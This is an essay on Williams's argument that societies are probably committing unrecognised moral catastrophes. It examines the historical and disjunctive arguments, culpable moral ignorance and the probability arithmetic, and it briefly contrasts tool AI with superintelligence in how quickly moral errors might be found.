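# Ongoing moral catastrophe and the cost of slower moral discovery

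## What is an unrecognised moral catastrophe?

An unrecognised moral catastrophe is a grave wrong that a society commits on a large scale while most of its members see nothing seriously wrong in it. The exposure of newborn children in the Roman Empire, which meant abandoning them for someone else to raise or to die, looks like one. In June of 1 BC, a man named Hilarion wrote home to his wife, Alis. He was probably a labourer who had gone to Alexandria for work, according to Caragounis in *Hilarion's Letter to his Wife Alis*. In the affectionate letter, translated in Diotima's *Oxyrhynchus, Egypt, 1 B.C.*, he begs Alis to take care of their small child, promises to send his wages as soon as he has them, and asks how he could possibly forget her. He also tells her that if she bears a boy, she should let it live, but "if it is a female, expose it". One letter cannot establish what a whole empire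 thought, but Bagnall, in *Missing Females*, reports the historian William Harris's view that exposure was relatively common, probably befell more girls than boys, and was an important source of slaves.

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argued that liberal Western societies, especially the United States, are probably committing an unrecognised moral catastrophe today, because nearly every earlier society did and there are a great many ways to go badly wrong. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a catastrophe, for which Williams sets three conditions. First, the wrong must be serious. If it harms people, the harm must be closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. Second, it must be large in scale, so a single wrongful execution is a tragedy but does not qualify. Third, many members of the society must share responsibility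 for it. Williams's examples include Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced, Germans who took no part in genocide but backed the Nazis for economic or patriotic reasons, and anyone who opposed these evils less actively than they should have.

The victims of such a wrong suffer what Williams calls a material catastrophe, while the moral catastrophe happens to the people who committed it or went along with it.

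The definition doesn't specify a number of victims, but when Williams turns to present-day candidates, he looks for wrongs with about a million victims a year, or something morally comparable. That is roughly how many Jews the Nazis killed per year during the Holocaust. Williams chose the comparison to convey how severe the worry is, and says that a modern wrong of that size need not be fully on a par with the Holocaust, which was evil in other ways too. "Morally comparable" wrongs can include a failure to rescue, since Williams does not assume that harming people is the only way to do serious wrong. The figure of a million a year is also meant for a very populous modern country. The Roman Empire had far fewer people than the United States has now, so infant exposure could meet the three conditions with fewer victims.

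### Wrongdoing or lost value

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on how to make the long-run future go well, uses the same term more loosely. In the relevant essay, co-written with Fin Moorhouse, a moral catastrophe is mainly a large enough loss of value. Nobody need have done wrong, and responsibility need not be widespread. The two definitions often cover the same cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill list slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment, mass disenfranchisement and rigid social ranks as past catastrophes, and add that the wrongness was often not obvious even to the victims. Williams's definition plainly covers slavery and, on any ordinary reading, most of the rest.

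The two uses differ over missed opportunities. A future civilisation might stay within one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on some views of value, it would have missed nearly everything it could have had. Yet its members may never have killed, enslaved or cheated anyone. This would be a moral catastrophe in the loose sense, but in Williams's sense only if people have a duty to build so large a future. Williams allows that we might be mistaken about a duty of roughly that kind, so the two uses are closer than they first appear.

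Any estimate of how much is lost through delay depends on the definition of moral catastrophe. In Williams's sense, the harm falls mainly on victims, each year that the practice lasts. If unrealised value also counts, the total can be billions of times larger, and it depends heavily on contested views about how much it matters that more people come to exist.

### Doing wrong without knowing it

A person can do wrong unknowingly because of a false belief about morality or about the world. Williams illustrates this with two anti-Semites. One thinks that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, which is a moral error. The other thinks that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation, which is a factual error. Williams thinks neither is much guiltier than the other, because both are engaged in the same project.

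Mistakes that look purely factual can also involve moral error. Arpaly observes in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"* that many of the factual beliefs people cite to excuse cruelty would not justify it even if they were true. Even if a Jewish organisation really had killed a tsar, that would not have justified killing a single child in a pogrom. Similarly, a moral error must underlie the factual error of Williams's conspiracy theorist, because even a real conspiracy would not have made it right to murder infants.

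Arpaly gives a clearer case of factual error, in which a mother discourages her daughter's interest in abstract subjects because a reputable physician has told her that such study could ruin the girl's reproductive organs. The mother also assumes that her daughter will want children more than anything else. If she learned that the physician was wrong, she would no longer have this reason to discourage her. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) describes a case at the other extreme, an ancient slaveholder whose slaves were captured in battle. Nobody thought they were an inferior kind of human being, and everybody agreed that slavery was awful for the slave. The slaveholder could know every relevant fact and still believe that he was entitled to own them.

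One rough test of a suspected wrong, then, is whether the practice would be acceptable if the factual beliefs behind it were true. If so, better evidence could be enough to show people their mistake. Otherwise, somebody has to change a moral view, which data alone won't bring about. Many real cases are probably mixed, so moral discovery (coming to know that a practice is wrong) can result from new facts, new moral argument, or both.

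### Can a whole society be wrong?

The discussion so far assumes that a society can live up to its own standards and still do terrible wrong. A moral relativist or non-realist may deny this, because if there is no morality beyond what individuals and societies happen to hold, there is nothing for a whole society to get wrong. Williams mostly sets this view aside and writes for fellow moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Williams offers everyone else the conviction that a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the human condition still led a life that was a spectacular moral failure. Many people will share that conviction, but it is not an argument for those who don't.

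MacAskill suggests that anti-realists can replace the realist's "correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Williams's claim then becomes that our society is doing, on a vast scale, something its members would condemn if they had thought about it long and well enough. An anti-realist can think this is probable and want to find out soon.

The translation is imperfect. Two people might reflect ideally and reach different conclusions, in which case there may be no single catastrophe for both of them to discover. And ideal reflection is irrelevant to a relativist who thinks a society's present code settles what is right. But even that relativist has to accept that a society can break its own code through factual mistakes. For example, a society whose code forbids the needless killing of self-aware animals can violate it for centuries if it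 is wrong about which animals are self-aware.

The other denial grants that morality is objective but holds that innocent ignorance always excuses. Williams attributes this view to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, Zimmerman argues that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. People cannot simply choose what to believe, so blame for ignorance has to come from something they did or failed to do earlier, such as refusing to look into a question. But that earlier act is blameworthy only if they believed at the time that it was wrong, or if they were to blame for not seeing this, in which case the same argument applies again. So there is blame only if the chain began with somebody knowingly doing wrong. Zimmerman thinks that ignorant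 behaviour rarely has such an origin. Robichaud (2025), in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, a review of Zimmerman's 2022 book, reports that Zimmerman still defends the thesis while calling it "pretty radical".

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, makes a similar argument about an ordinary Sumerian lord who buys and sells people, forces them to work and separates their families. Rosen has no doubt this is wrong. But nobody in the lord's world had ever made a case against slavery, and it would have taken a moral genius to construct one from nothing. So Rosen thinks blame is out of place, and the fitting response is something more like rueful regret at human history.

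One of Harman's replies, which draws on the philosopher Moody-Adams, is that people who profit from a practice often fail to see that it is wrong because they do not want to see it, which makes their ignorance look much less innocent. Another is that being unsure differs from being confidently mistaken. A woman who spoons white powder into a man's coffee, thinking it as likely to be cyanide as sugar, cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know. So anyone who has come to suspect, as Williams does, that some catastrophe is under way is no longer ignorant in quite the same way as the lord, although they still do not know which practice to stop.

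An excuse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines it, blocks blame for an act that is still wrong. Even if the excuse worked, the Sumerian would still have wronged his slaves. But it would put pressure on Williams's third condition, that responsibility be widely shared. Williams sometimes writes as if responsibility meant blame, and says that the blame for slavery extends to people who owned no slaves. Elsewhere the article allows that a sincere wrongdoer may deserve less punishment, and that one might call the whole thing an innocent mistake or bad luck. It is safer to read responsibility as taking part in a wrong or failing to oppose it, because the condition can then still be met where nobody is to blame.

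Zimmerman's book also contains a claim that would weaken Williams's case more. He holds that what people ought to do depends on the evidence available to them, so a doctor choosing among three drugs ought to give the one the evidence favours, even if another would work best. Littlejohn, in a critical notice also titled *Living with Uncertainty*, explains that Zimmerman extends this to evidence about values, so that ignorance can make an act permissible, not merely blameless. On this view, if the ancient world had no evidence against slavery, its slaveholders did nothing wrong by owning slaves.

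That is hard to accept. Littlejohn worries that as a person's moral outlook gets further from the truth, worse and worse acts will be acceptable under a view of this kind. The view also seems to imply that people who cause harm owe their victims compensation only if the act looked risky from their own perspective. And Zimmerman concedes having little to say about when evidence counts as "available", which we would need to know to judge the case of Sumer. Someone who accepts the view despite these problems still has a reason to care about delay, because the slaves are just as badly off whether or not anyone acted wrongly, and a moral catastrophe in the loose sense doesn't require a wrongdoer.

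### From seeing a wrong to ending it

It helps to distinguish three stages in ending a wrong: recognition, when someone sees that the practice is wrong; uptake, when enough people accept this; and correction, when the practice changes. Williams distinguishes only two, recognising the wrong and implementing the change, and treats the spread of the idea as part of recognising it. But uptake should be a separate stage, because an idea can be sound and public without enough people accepting it.

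In Williams's example, a philosopher knows that people ought to protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to design a fishing net that does not harm them. Yet dolphins go on dying in nets. Nobody has recognised the wrong yet, because the philosopher has not heard about dolphins and the scientist has not drawn the moral conclusion. Once those two talk, somebody recognises it. The engineer's design then makes the remedy less of a sacrifice, since people can go on eating fish. But the dolphins keep dying until the conclusion reaches the fishermen, or a legislature with the power to regulate them, and the boats carry different nets. Williams holds that a society on course to correct its error is still committing it. The cost of delay is the wrong done between when people could have ended a practice and when they do.

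Artificial intelligence could change how long those stages take. Some proposals, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre's, would have humanity build tool AI and forgo superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Tool AI stays under human control because no single system combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman ability. A superintelligence might find moral errors sooner than people using tool AI would, if only because it could combine the philosopher's, the scientist's and the engineer's knowledge at once. In that case, forgoing it would leave some victims waiting longer. But finding the error would not by itself get the fishermen to change their nets, and a superintelligence might commit new moral errors or make existing ones permanent.

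## Does history suggest that we are committing one?

One of the two reasons that Williams gives for thinking that a moral catastrophe is under way comes from history. He calls it the Inductive Worry. With its steps separated, the argument runs:

1. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs on a large scale.
2. Many of the people who took part sincerely thought they were behaving well.
3. We are in much the same position as they were when it comes to judging our own morals.
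4. So our society probably has grave moral blind spots too.

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, a chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that "ages are no more infallible than individuals", since every age has held opinions that later ones found false and even absurd. According to Sevilla's *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead similarly argues that past moral errors were widespread and biased, and that people made them even on matters where they felt very confident.

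The evidence for the opening premise is strong. Williams asks for one society, other than our own, that did not discriminate systematically, launch unnecessary wars and routinely torture prisoners, and he doubts that there is one. Huemer (2016) notes in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that people in the Middle Ages could be put to death for stealing cabbages or picking up sticks on the Sabbath, that moral authorities often endorsed slavery, and that in 1800 no country was a genuine democracy by modern standards.

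Williams offers less evidence that the perpetrators were sincere. Crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors killed and tortured for a God whom they called good and just. Many colonisers were proud to be spreading civilisation, and men who stone their wives or daughters to death say that decency and honour require it. Williams finds it hard to believe that so many people were pretending, but he admits that he is not a historian and that this is largely his own impression. Some of the texts that Huemer quotes support Williams, because they don't read like excuses for something the writers knew to be wrong. Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as "a species of hunting or war". The Book of Exodus spares an owner from punishment if a beaten slave gets up after a day or two, because the slave is his property.

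Williams supports the third premise with the example of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. He agrees that this was progress. But they still crucified people and owned slaves, and they didn't realise how much further they had to go. Like them, we can see how far we have come but not how much is left.

Williams accepts that the pattern may break one day, when some generation arrives at the true values, but he thinks it naive to assume that the generation is ours. The first generation to get everything right, he writes, will probably "have parents who got nearly everything right". His generation did not have such parents. His own grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, and if today's values are correct, his generation was the first to find them obvious rather than new.

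This reply assumes that moral views change in fairly small steps. According to Huemer, even unusually perceptive people find it hard to move far from the norms they grew up with, which suggests that moral views usually do change this way. John Locke saw that it was wrong to persecute people for belonging to another religion, yet he refused to tolerate atheists because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. It would be odd for one generation to get from segregation to the whole moral truth. In *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell likewise see little reason, given our predecessors' errors, to believe that humans can now discern all the moral facts.

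But hardly anybody claims to have everything right. A more modest defender of the present would say that liberal societies have got rid of their worst faults and are left with lesser ones. Williams concludes that we are making some moral error, that it is grave enough to be a catastrophe, and that we can't see it. The point about parents is good evidence that we are making an error, but much weaker evidence that the error is grave.

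### The trend is improving

The modest defender can point to the direction of change. Huemer reports that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He cites estimates that between ten and thirty per cent of deaths in primitive societies were killings by other people. Since 1800 every country has outlawed slavery, about half have become democracies, and nearly all the peoples Britain and France had conquered have regained their independence.

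Huemer explains the trend as moral discovery. At any time, some people are a little less biased than their contemporaries and notice part of what is wrong. They tend to argue better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders, so they move opinion some way towards the truth. The next generation of reformers starts from there, so nobody has to see the whole truth alone. If this is right, the average of all past societies is a poor guide to our own morals, just as the average survival rate of children over the last two thousand years is a poor guide to a modern child's chances.

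*Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post that joins Huemer's argument to Williams's, draws the opposite lesson. It argues that improvement is also bad news, because it suggests that we haven't yet progressed enough to recognise the catastrophes we are living through. But past improvement shows that earlier moral views were worse than ours, without showing how far ours are from being right. Huemer expects further moral progress, but the remaining errors could still be fairly small.

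A better reply is to consider only the past societies most like our own. In 1950, only two or three generations ago, the United States had elections, universities, a free press and a long history of liberal reform. It also had racial segregation by law, and Huemer himself notes that before the 1960s "explicit racism was perfectly socially acceptable". Britain and France were democracies too, and still ruled large empires. Citizens of all three countries could have correctly said that they had improved a great deal on their ancestors.

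There is little sign that moral change is slowing down. Huemer thinks it has accelerated over the last two centuries, and even over the last fifty years. If societies were running out of grave errors to correct, we might expect them to be finding fewer, although they could also be correcting old errors faster.

Falling rates of violence are less reassuring than they look, because a country of 300 million people could treat more than 99 per cent of them impeccably and still have the million victims a year that Williams looks for. That is one in every 300 people, and victims abroad and animals would add to the total.

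The trend therefore weakens the claim that we are committing a grave error, but barely affects the claim that we are committing some error. Most of the hundreds of generations that Williams cites inherited slavery and conquest from the one before, so they don't count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. The case for a grave error today has to depend mainly on a handful of recent societies, all of which committed grave errors. Their record makes a grave error today quite likely, but not nearly as certain as the full list of past societies seems to make it.

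### Can we convict the past with views we distrust?

Williams has to rely on present-day moral views to condemn the Romans, but he then concludes that those views are probably wrong about something important. If they are, it is unclear why we should trust them about the Romans.

The same puzzle arises in the philosophy of science. The pessimistic induction is the argument that past theories were successful but turned out to be false, so today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too. Oseroff (2017) builds a parallel argument about history. Historians have a record of interpreting the same data in incompatible ways, so perhaps we shouldn't believe them when they report a long line of failed scientific theories, which would leave the pessimistic induction without its premise. Oseroff suspects that something must be wrong with this argument. In *The Self-Undermining Arguments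 from Disagreement*, Sampson makes a similar charge against people who argue from widespread moral disagreement to moral scepticism, saying that such arguments fail by their own standards.

Williams concludes that some of our moral beliefs are badly wrong. It would be a mistake to infer that all of them are, since most could still be right. Someone who writes a long book can stand by every sentence and still expect that there is a mistake in it somewhere. And the beliefs by which we condemn the Romans are among the most secure we have. Huemer says that even if we don't quite know how we ought to act, we know we ought not to hold slaves, torture suspects until they confess, or attack people to take their land.

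A stronger version of this objection would not help someone defend the present. If our moral views are too unreliable for us to conclude that crucifixion was wrong, then the argument from history no longer shows that we are probably doing something terrible, but we also have no grounds for thinking that we aren't.

Still, this reply weakens the third premise, which says that our position is much the same as Aristotle's. If we can be sure about slavery when he was wrong about it, our position must be better than his in some way. Huemer compares our moral beliefs to our beliefs about the age of the Earth. Most people who believe that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old have never examined the evidence. They trust their culture, just as an ancient Egyptian did who believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. The difference is that modern culture got its belief from science, which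 is a reliable process. Huemer thinks that our culture also got its condemnation of slavery from a reliable process, the long succession of reformers described above.

If so, how much we should trust a moral belief depends on how we came by it. The belief that slavery is wrong has survived a long public fight. But when we believe a practice is harmless and nobody has ever seriously questioned that belief, we really are in the Romans' position. So the third premise should be narrower than Williams makes it, and cover only what our society has not examined, or has examined badly. The narrower premise still supports his conclusion. It leaves fewer areas where we could be wrong, but it gives no reason to think an error in one of them would be minor, and we would be more likely to miss it.

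Danaher (2019), in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?*, raises a related dilemma. If our moral uncertainty is as pervasive as Williams seems to think, then trying to speed up moral learning is itself a moral risk, and many revolutionaries have led their societies into ruin. If instead some moral beliefs are certain, people will cling to them "like life rafts" and allow only the reforms that fit, so the response to the problem will be more conservative than Williams expects. With the narrower premise, Williams can probably accept this last result, because a society that continues to condemn slavery and torture can still question many other things.

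### Perhaps values only drift

A sceptic can explain the whole historical record without assuming that anyone made a moral error. Values change, and each generation finds fault with its ancestors because it judges them by its own values. A commenter on a LessWrong post about Williams accepts that people a hundred years from now may see moral catastrophes in our society, but adds that "there's no one true reference frame".

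Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that even the appearance of moral progress depends partly on which beings people count. Those who describe an "expanding circle" of moral concern highlight the beings that modern ethics has let in and ignore those it has shut out. Gods, spirits and sacred places used to make up a huge part of the circle. Modern people have dropped almost all of them, and don't count this as a narrowing because they think such beings never existed. They may well be right, but then the apparent expansion depends largely on a factual judgement, and the history of the circle isn't independent evidence that our values are improving.

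Huemer answers that drift should look random, but attitudes to slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage and colonial rule all moved in one direction, for centuries, in nearly every country, and the changes all fit the idea of equal respect for persons. He finds it hard to believe that so many changes had separate causes that happened to coincide. If slavery ended because it suited farming economies better than industrial ones, for example, some other trend has to explain the vote for women, and another the spread of democracy.

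Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the historical data fit better with moral anti-realism, and that anti-realists are better able to explain them than philosophers have appreciated. One possible explanation is that wealth, schooling and trade, which tend to spread together, push many values the same way at once. The shared direction would then have a common cause and not be a coincidence. Countries that took their institutions from Europe or the United States also don't count as independent evidence.

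Huemer considers the idea that prosperity makes people liberal. He objects that the aristocrats of the past were prosperous and secure, yet they were the oppressors. This is a good objection to the claim that personal comfort is the cause. He also considers the idea that people respond to the prosperity of their whole society, but he rejects only a version that depends on a gene, which evolution would not have had time to select. A prosperous society's schools and markets could make people more liberal without any special gene.

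The worldwide trend is weak evidence of moral discovery if good arguments did little to change people's minds. The philosopher Michael Smith claimed that moral argument helped to remove entrenched disagreements in the past. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this claim the Historical Thesis and examines whether it is true.

Williams's argument doesn't depend on the trend. He thinks that the Romans were wrong because of what they did to the people they enslaved and crucified, not because later people condemned them, and that they would have been just as wrong if nobody had ever changed their mind. A sceptic who denies this is rejecting moral realism, which is a different dispute.

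Drift in values also can't account for errors of fact. Huemer describes how interrogators tortured a suspected witch until she confessed and named others, whom they could then torture. This was a terrible mistake even by the interrogators' own standards, because none of the victims had the powers they were accused of using. So someone who thinks that values only drift should still accept that past societies did dreadful things because of false beliefs about the world, and could not see it, and that we may be doing the same. This narrower induction still supports all three claims, but less strongly, since many past wrongs did not depend on a factual mistake. On this view, however, we gain nothing by reaching the next century's values early, and delay does harm only when it slows us in learning the relevant facts.

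### Some people did see it

Slaves knew that something was wrong with slavery, and Michele Moody-Adams argues that slave owners could have known it too. She calls such ignorance affected, meaning that it involves a choice not to know something morally important that "would be easy to know but for that choice" (quoted in Benson, *Culture and Responsibility*). If most past catastrophes were like this, they were never really undiscovered, and history gives us little reason to fear a wrong that nobody today can see.

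Benson agrees that moral ignorance is culpable more often than people admit, but doubts that this explanation covers every case. Aristotle had the usual incentives not to question slavery but examined it anyway. He knew of possible ethical objections, disagreed with the conventional justifications, and concluded that some slavery was natural. Benson thinks slavery itself may have misled him. As an aristocrat, Aristotle would never have worked beside slaves and probably knew few of them well, so he had little chance to see what they were capable of.

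A slave could be ignorant too. Benson imagines a man born into Greek slavery and raised to see himself mainly as another person's equipment. To question slavery, he would first have to think of it as an institution that people could discuss and change, but almost everyone around him treats it as a fact of life. He might resent his master and still accept slavery as necessary. It is hard to say that he is ignoring the wrong for his own benefit.

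There are also positions in between. According to *Knowing Better*, people can be culpable for ignorance that serves their interests, even if they didn't choose it, when the facts are easy to know. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* traces much moral ignorance to vice, which need not involve any earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, agrees with Moody-Adams that inability is generally no excuse, but bases this on the responsibilities people have as members of a group that acts together. These are mainly accounts of blame, whereas the historical argument needs only the weaker claim that most people failed to see the wrong, whether or not they could have helped it.

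It is hard to know how many people saw that slavery was wrong. The LessWrong post about Williams asserts that no record survives of anyone proposing to abolish slavery in the first several thousand years of civilisation. That may be true, but slaves wrote few of the records, and a person can hate slavery without imagining that it could be abolished.

The historical evidence weakens the claim of invisibility more than the other two claims. Most of society could still fail to recognise a present-day catastrophe, but some people probably do recognise it. Some of those whom most of us now dismiss as cranks or extremists may be describing it accurately. They are hard to identify because the people we dismiss contradict each other, and because some victims cannot speak for themselves, such as newborn girls left outside in Roman Egypt or pigs today.

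Beckstead, whom Sevilla quotes, thinks that our moral judgements contain errors that are "hard to detect and hard to correct". If Moody-Adams is right, many of these errors are easy to detect but hard to correct. Faster moral discovery would then save fewer victims than one might hope, because the long delay comes between recognising the errors and correcting them.

### What if the past was right?

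A moral conservative might reject the historical premise by arguing that past societies had better values than ours. Danaher replies that it would take "a lot of special pleading" to deny that slavery and genocide were catastrophes. That is true, but few conservatives want to defend either. A conservative could more plausibly condemn slavery and still think that earlier generations understood some things we have forgotten, perhaps about marriage, worship or the protection of unborn life. Many people also have a general sense of decline. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) mentions international polls by YouGov and Ipsos MORI in which most people thought the world was getting worse, although they may not all have meant morally worse.

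This conservative rejects part of Williams's argument but still agrees with its conclusion. A conservative might well believe in two of the possible catastrophes that Williams lists. If human fetuses have as much right to life as other people, then by 2015 the United States had tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. If keeping a promise matters about as much as not harming people, then divorce involves wrongdoing on an enormous scale, because more than 800,000 American couples divorce each year after vowing to stay together until death. Someone who holds either view already thinks that a grave wrong is under way and that much of society doesn't recognize it, though they recognize it themselves.

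It is much harder to defend both past and present societies, because they disagree about slavery, wars of conquest and whether adultery deserves death. At least one confident society has therefore been wrong about each. This alone doesn't prove that present societies are doing anything gravely wrong. If slavery were permissible, banning it might wrong the owners, but far less than slavery wrongs slaves if it is impermissible. But whichever side one takes, the disagreement shows that a society's confidence in its values is poor evidence that they are right.

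The real disagreement between the conservative and Williams is over the speed of moral change. If our values have been getting worse, faster change would have brought the catastrophe on sooner, and older practices spared people for as long as they lasted. Anyone unsure which of them is right about a particular change has to weigh the harm of making it too early against the harm of making it too late.

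## Does the number of possible mistakes make one likely?

Williams's other reason for thinking that a moral catastrophe is under way is that a society can go badly wrong in many ways and has to avoid all of them. Even someone who thinks each mistake unlikely should therefore expect at least one. This argument does not depend on history. Williams calls it the Disjunctive Worry, after the logician's term for an "either ... or" statement. He asks activists to imagine that all their causes have triumphed and that society runs exactly as they think best. He thinks a catastrophe would probably be taking place even then.

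### Seven kinds of mistake

Williams describes seven things that a society could get wrong:

1. Who has moral standing, meaning whose interests count for their own sake. Human fetuses might have as much of it as adults.
2. What harms those who have it. Williams's example is Richard Dawkins's claim that religious indoctrination can damage children badly enough to count as abuse.
3. What people owe each other besides not doing harm, such as keeping promises.
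4. How to weigh one person's claims against another's, or against freedom, as in disputes over taxation and affirmative action.
5. How to prevent and respond to injustice. A country could be right about what is just and still imprison far too many people.
6. Which bad situations people may ignore. Rich countries could do much more for the very poor and the horribly oppressed.
7. What the living owe to the future. Present choices might decide whether humanity spreads to the stars or dies out in a natural disaster.

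Within any one kind of mistake, a society can err in opposite directions. If fetuses have the rights of persons, abortion is killing on a huge scale. If they have no moral standing, a culture that teaches women to carry unplanned pregnancies to term, at the expense of their education or career, may be imposing a life-changing burden they had no moral duty to bear. Moorhouse and MacAskill see the same danger in the treatment of future digital minds. People might own them like any other software, and the minds might fare far worse than they could have. Or people might give them full rights, including the vote, and the digital population might grow so fast that it soon held most of the control over society. If human values have some special importance, that could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

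When a society can err in opposite directions, neither extreme is safe. Criminal punishment can be too harsh, but it can also be so lenient that it wrongs the victims of crime. A government therefore cannot eliminate the risk of error by shortening sentences, because shorter sentences make excessive leniency more likely.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a society has 15 practices that might be catastrophic, and that we are 95 per cent confident that each one is not. Suppose also that the practices are independent, so that learning that one was catastrophic would not change our confidence in the rest. The chance that none is catastrophic is then 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46 per cent, so the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about 54 per cent. In general, with *n* independent practices that each have a chance *p* of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one is catastrophic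 is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Williams considers these figures very conservative. He suspects that a full list would have far more than 15 items, that some of them are much more than 5 per cent likely, and that many are mutually exclusive. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both more harshly than they deserve and more leniently than their victims deserve.

When errors exclude each other, their probabilities add up, so 15 mutually exclusive errors at 5 per cent each would give a 75 per cent chance of at least one error, but at most one of the 15 could be real. Many errors can occur together, since a society can jail too many people and also neglect the poor. A more realistic assumption is that errors exclude each other in pairs of opposites. Two opposite errors at 5 per cent each have a combined chance of 10 per cent, compared with 9.75 per cent if they were independent.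 With seven such pairs and one error left over, the chance of at least one error is 55 per cent instead of 54, so exclusion adds very little to Williams's case.

Correlation matters much more. If we are making either all 15 errors or none of them, the chance that we are making at least one is 5 per cent.

| How the 15 errors are related | Chance of at least one, at 5% each | Chance of at least one, at 1% each |
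|---|---|---|
| All stand or fall together | 5% | 1% |
| Three independent groups of five, each standing or falling together | 14% | 3% |
| All independent | 54% | 14% |
| Seven pairs of opposites and one left over | 55% | 14% |
| All exclude each other | 75% | 15% |

However the possible errors are correlated, the chance that we are making at least one can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the treatment of farm animals is catastrophic must therefore accept at least a 30 per cent chance of some ongoing catastrophe. But that person's conclusion rests mostly on their view of farm animals rather than on the number of possible mistakes.

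### What would make errors come together?

One false belief can produce many false conclusions. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi imagines an engineer who plans a moon landing with the wrong figure for lunar gravity, which throws off every calculation that depends on it. Similarly, if it is permissible for the state to tax people to pay for welfare, then a libertarian who denies this will be wrong about healthcare, unemployment insurance and subsidised housing.

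A whole society could share a root error of this kind. Suppose most of its members believe that failing to save people is far less serious than killing them. If they are wrong, their neglect of the global poor, of oppressed people abroad and of future generations might all be catastrophic, whereas if they are right, perhaps none of it is. These three entries on the list therefore largely depend on one question.

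However, a shared principle seldom settles practical questions by itself. Joshi discusses the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds this view could support or oppose a higher minimum wage or affirmative action, because economists disagree about whether minimum wages help the poorest or put them out of work, and scholars disagree about whether affirmative action helps the students it is meant for. Most of Williams's candidates likewise combine a moral claim with a factual one, so they are probably partly correlated. If each error has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one error should be somewhere between 5 and 54 per cent.

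Errors can also be correlated because of how people form their beliefs. Joshi reports a survey of 406 Americans on nine political issues, in which a single factor, roughly the left–right axis, accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their answers. People who wanted a higher minimum wage also tended to think that the police target African Americans unfairly, although neither belief is a reason for the other. If political loyalty shapes our confidence in many practices, we haven't checked them separately. Our errors are then more correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one practice is wrong. But we also have a reason to be less than 95 per cent confident in each practice, which raises that chance.

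In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden is less worried about such clusters of opinion. In his model, many people think for themselves and are more likely than not to be right about each question, so they tend to cluster around the true answers, even if other clusters form around opinion leaders. Hedden concludes that we can be nearly certain of the answers on which the clusters agree. This seems to support any practice that almost everyone in our society accepts.

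But in the model, people do better than chance on every question. Most free people in slaveholding societies did worse than chance on slavery, and if most people are more likely than not to be wrong about something, independent thinkers will mostly reach the wrong answer. Most of a society is by definition wrong about an unrecognised catastrophe, so agreement is weak evidence against one. Hedden also points out that any one person would rarely be right about everything. Someone who is 60 per cent reliable on each of ten unrelated questions has about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten right.

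The broadest source of correlation between the possible errors would be that moral realism is false. Williams says that the only way to escape his reasoning is to find a systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible, and non-realism might supply one. But doubts about realism weaken the argument less than one might expect. Someone might think there is a one in four chance that there are no moral facts for a society to get wrong. If the original 5 per cent figures assumed realism, this doubt lowers the total from 54 to 40 per cent. If they already allowed for the doubt, each error must have a chance of nearly 7 per cent if realism is true, and the total falls only to 48 per cent. Neither reduction applies to an anti-realist who thinks that a society can fail by the standards its members would hold after ideal reflection.

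### How should we count?

The answer also depends on how we divide up the possible mistakes. A blog post about Williams that also appeared on LessWrong lists twelve candidates. It counts factory farming separately from animal slaughter, and abortion separately from the natural deaths of fetuses, although the latter two are catastrophic only if fetuses matter a great deal. If each candidate had an independent 5 per cent chance of being a real mistake, the chance of at least one would be 46 per cent. Merging each of these two pairs into one candidate would lower that to 40 per cent. Listing chickens, pigs and fish separately would raise it, even though we would have learned nothing about morality.

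It is a mistake to divide one worry into several and then treat the parts as independent, though a long list is not a problem in itself. Factory farming and slaughter are partly separate worries, because it might be wrong to make animals suffer but acceptable to kill them painlessly. But they are also related, so together they should count as more than one possible error but less than two.

A more serious problem is that Williams offers the 5 per cent as an example and does not derive it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how such figures can mislead. The ordinary multiple-stage fallacy makes an event look unlikely by breaking it into many steps, all of which must happen, and slightly underestimating the probability of each. The reverse fallacy makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability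 of each. A reader's comment applies this criticism to a list of at least a dozen ways humanity might be evil.

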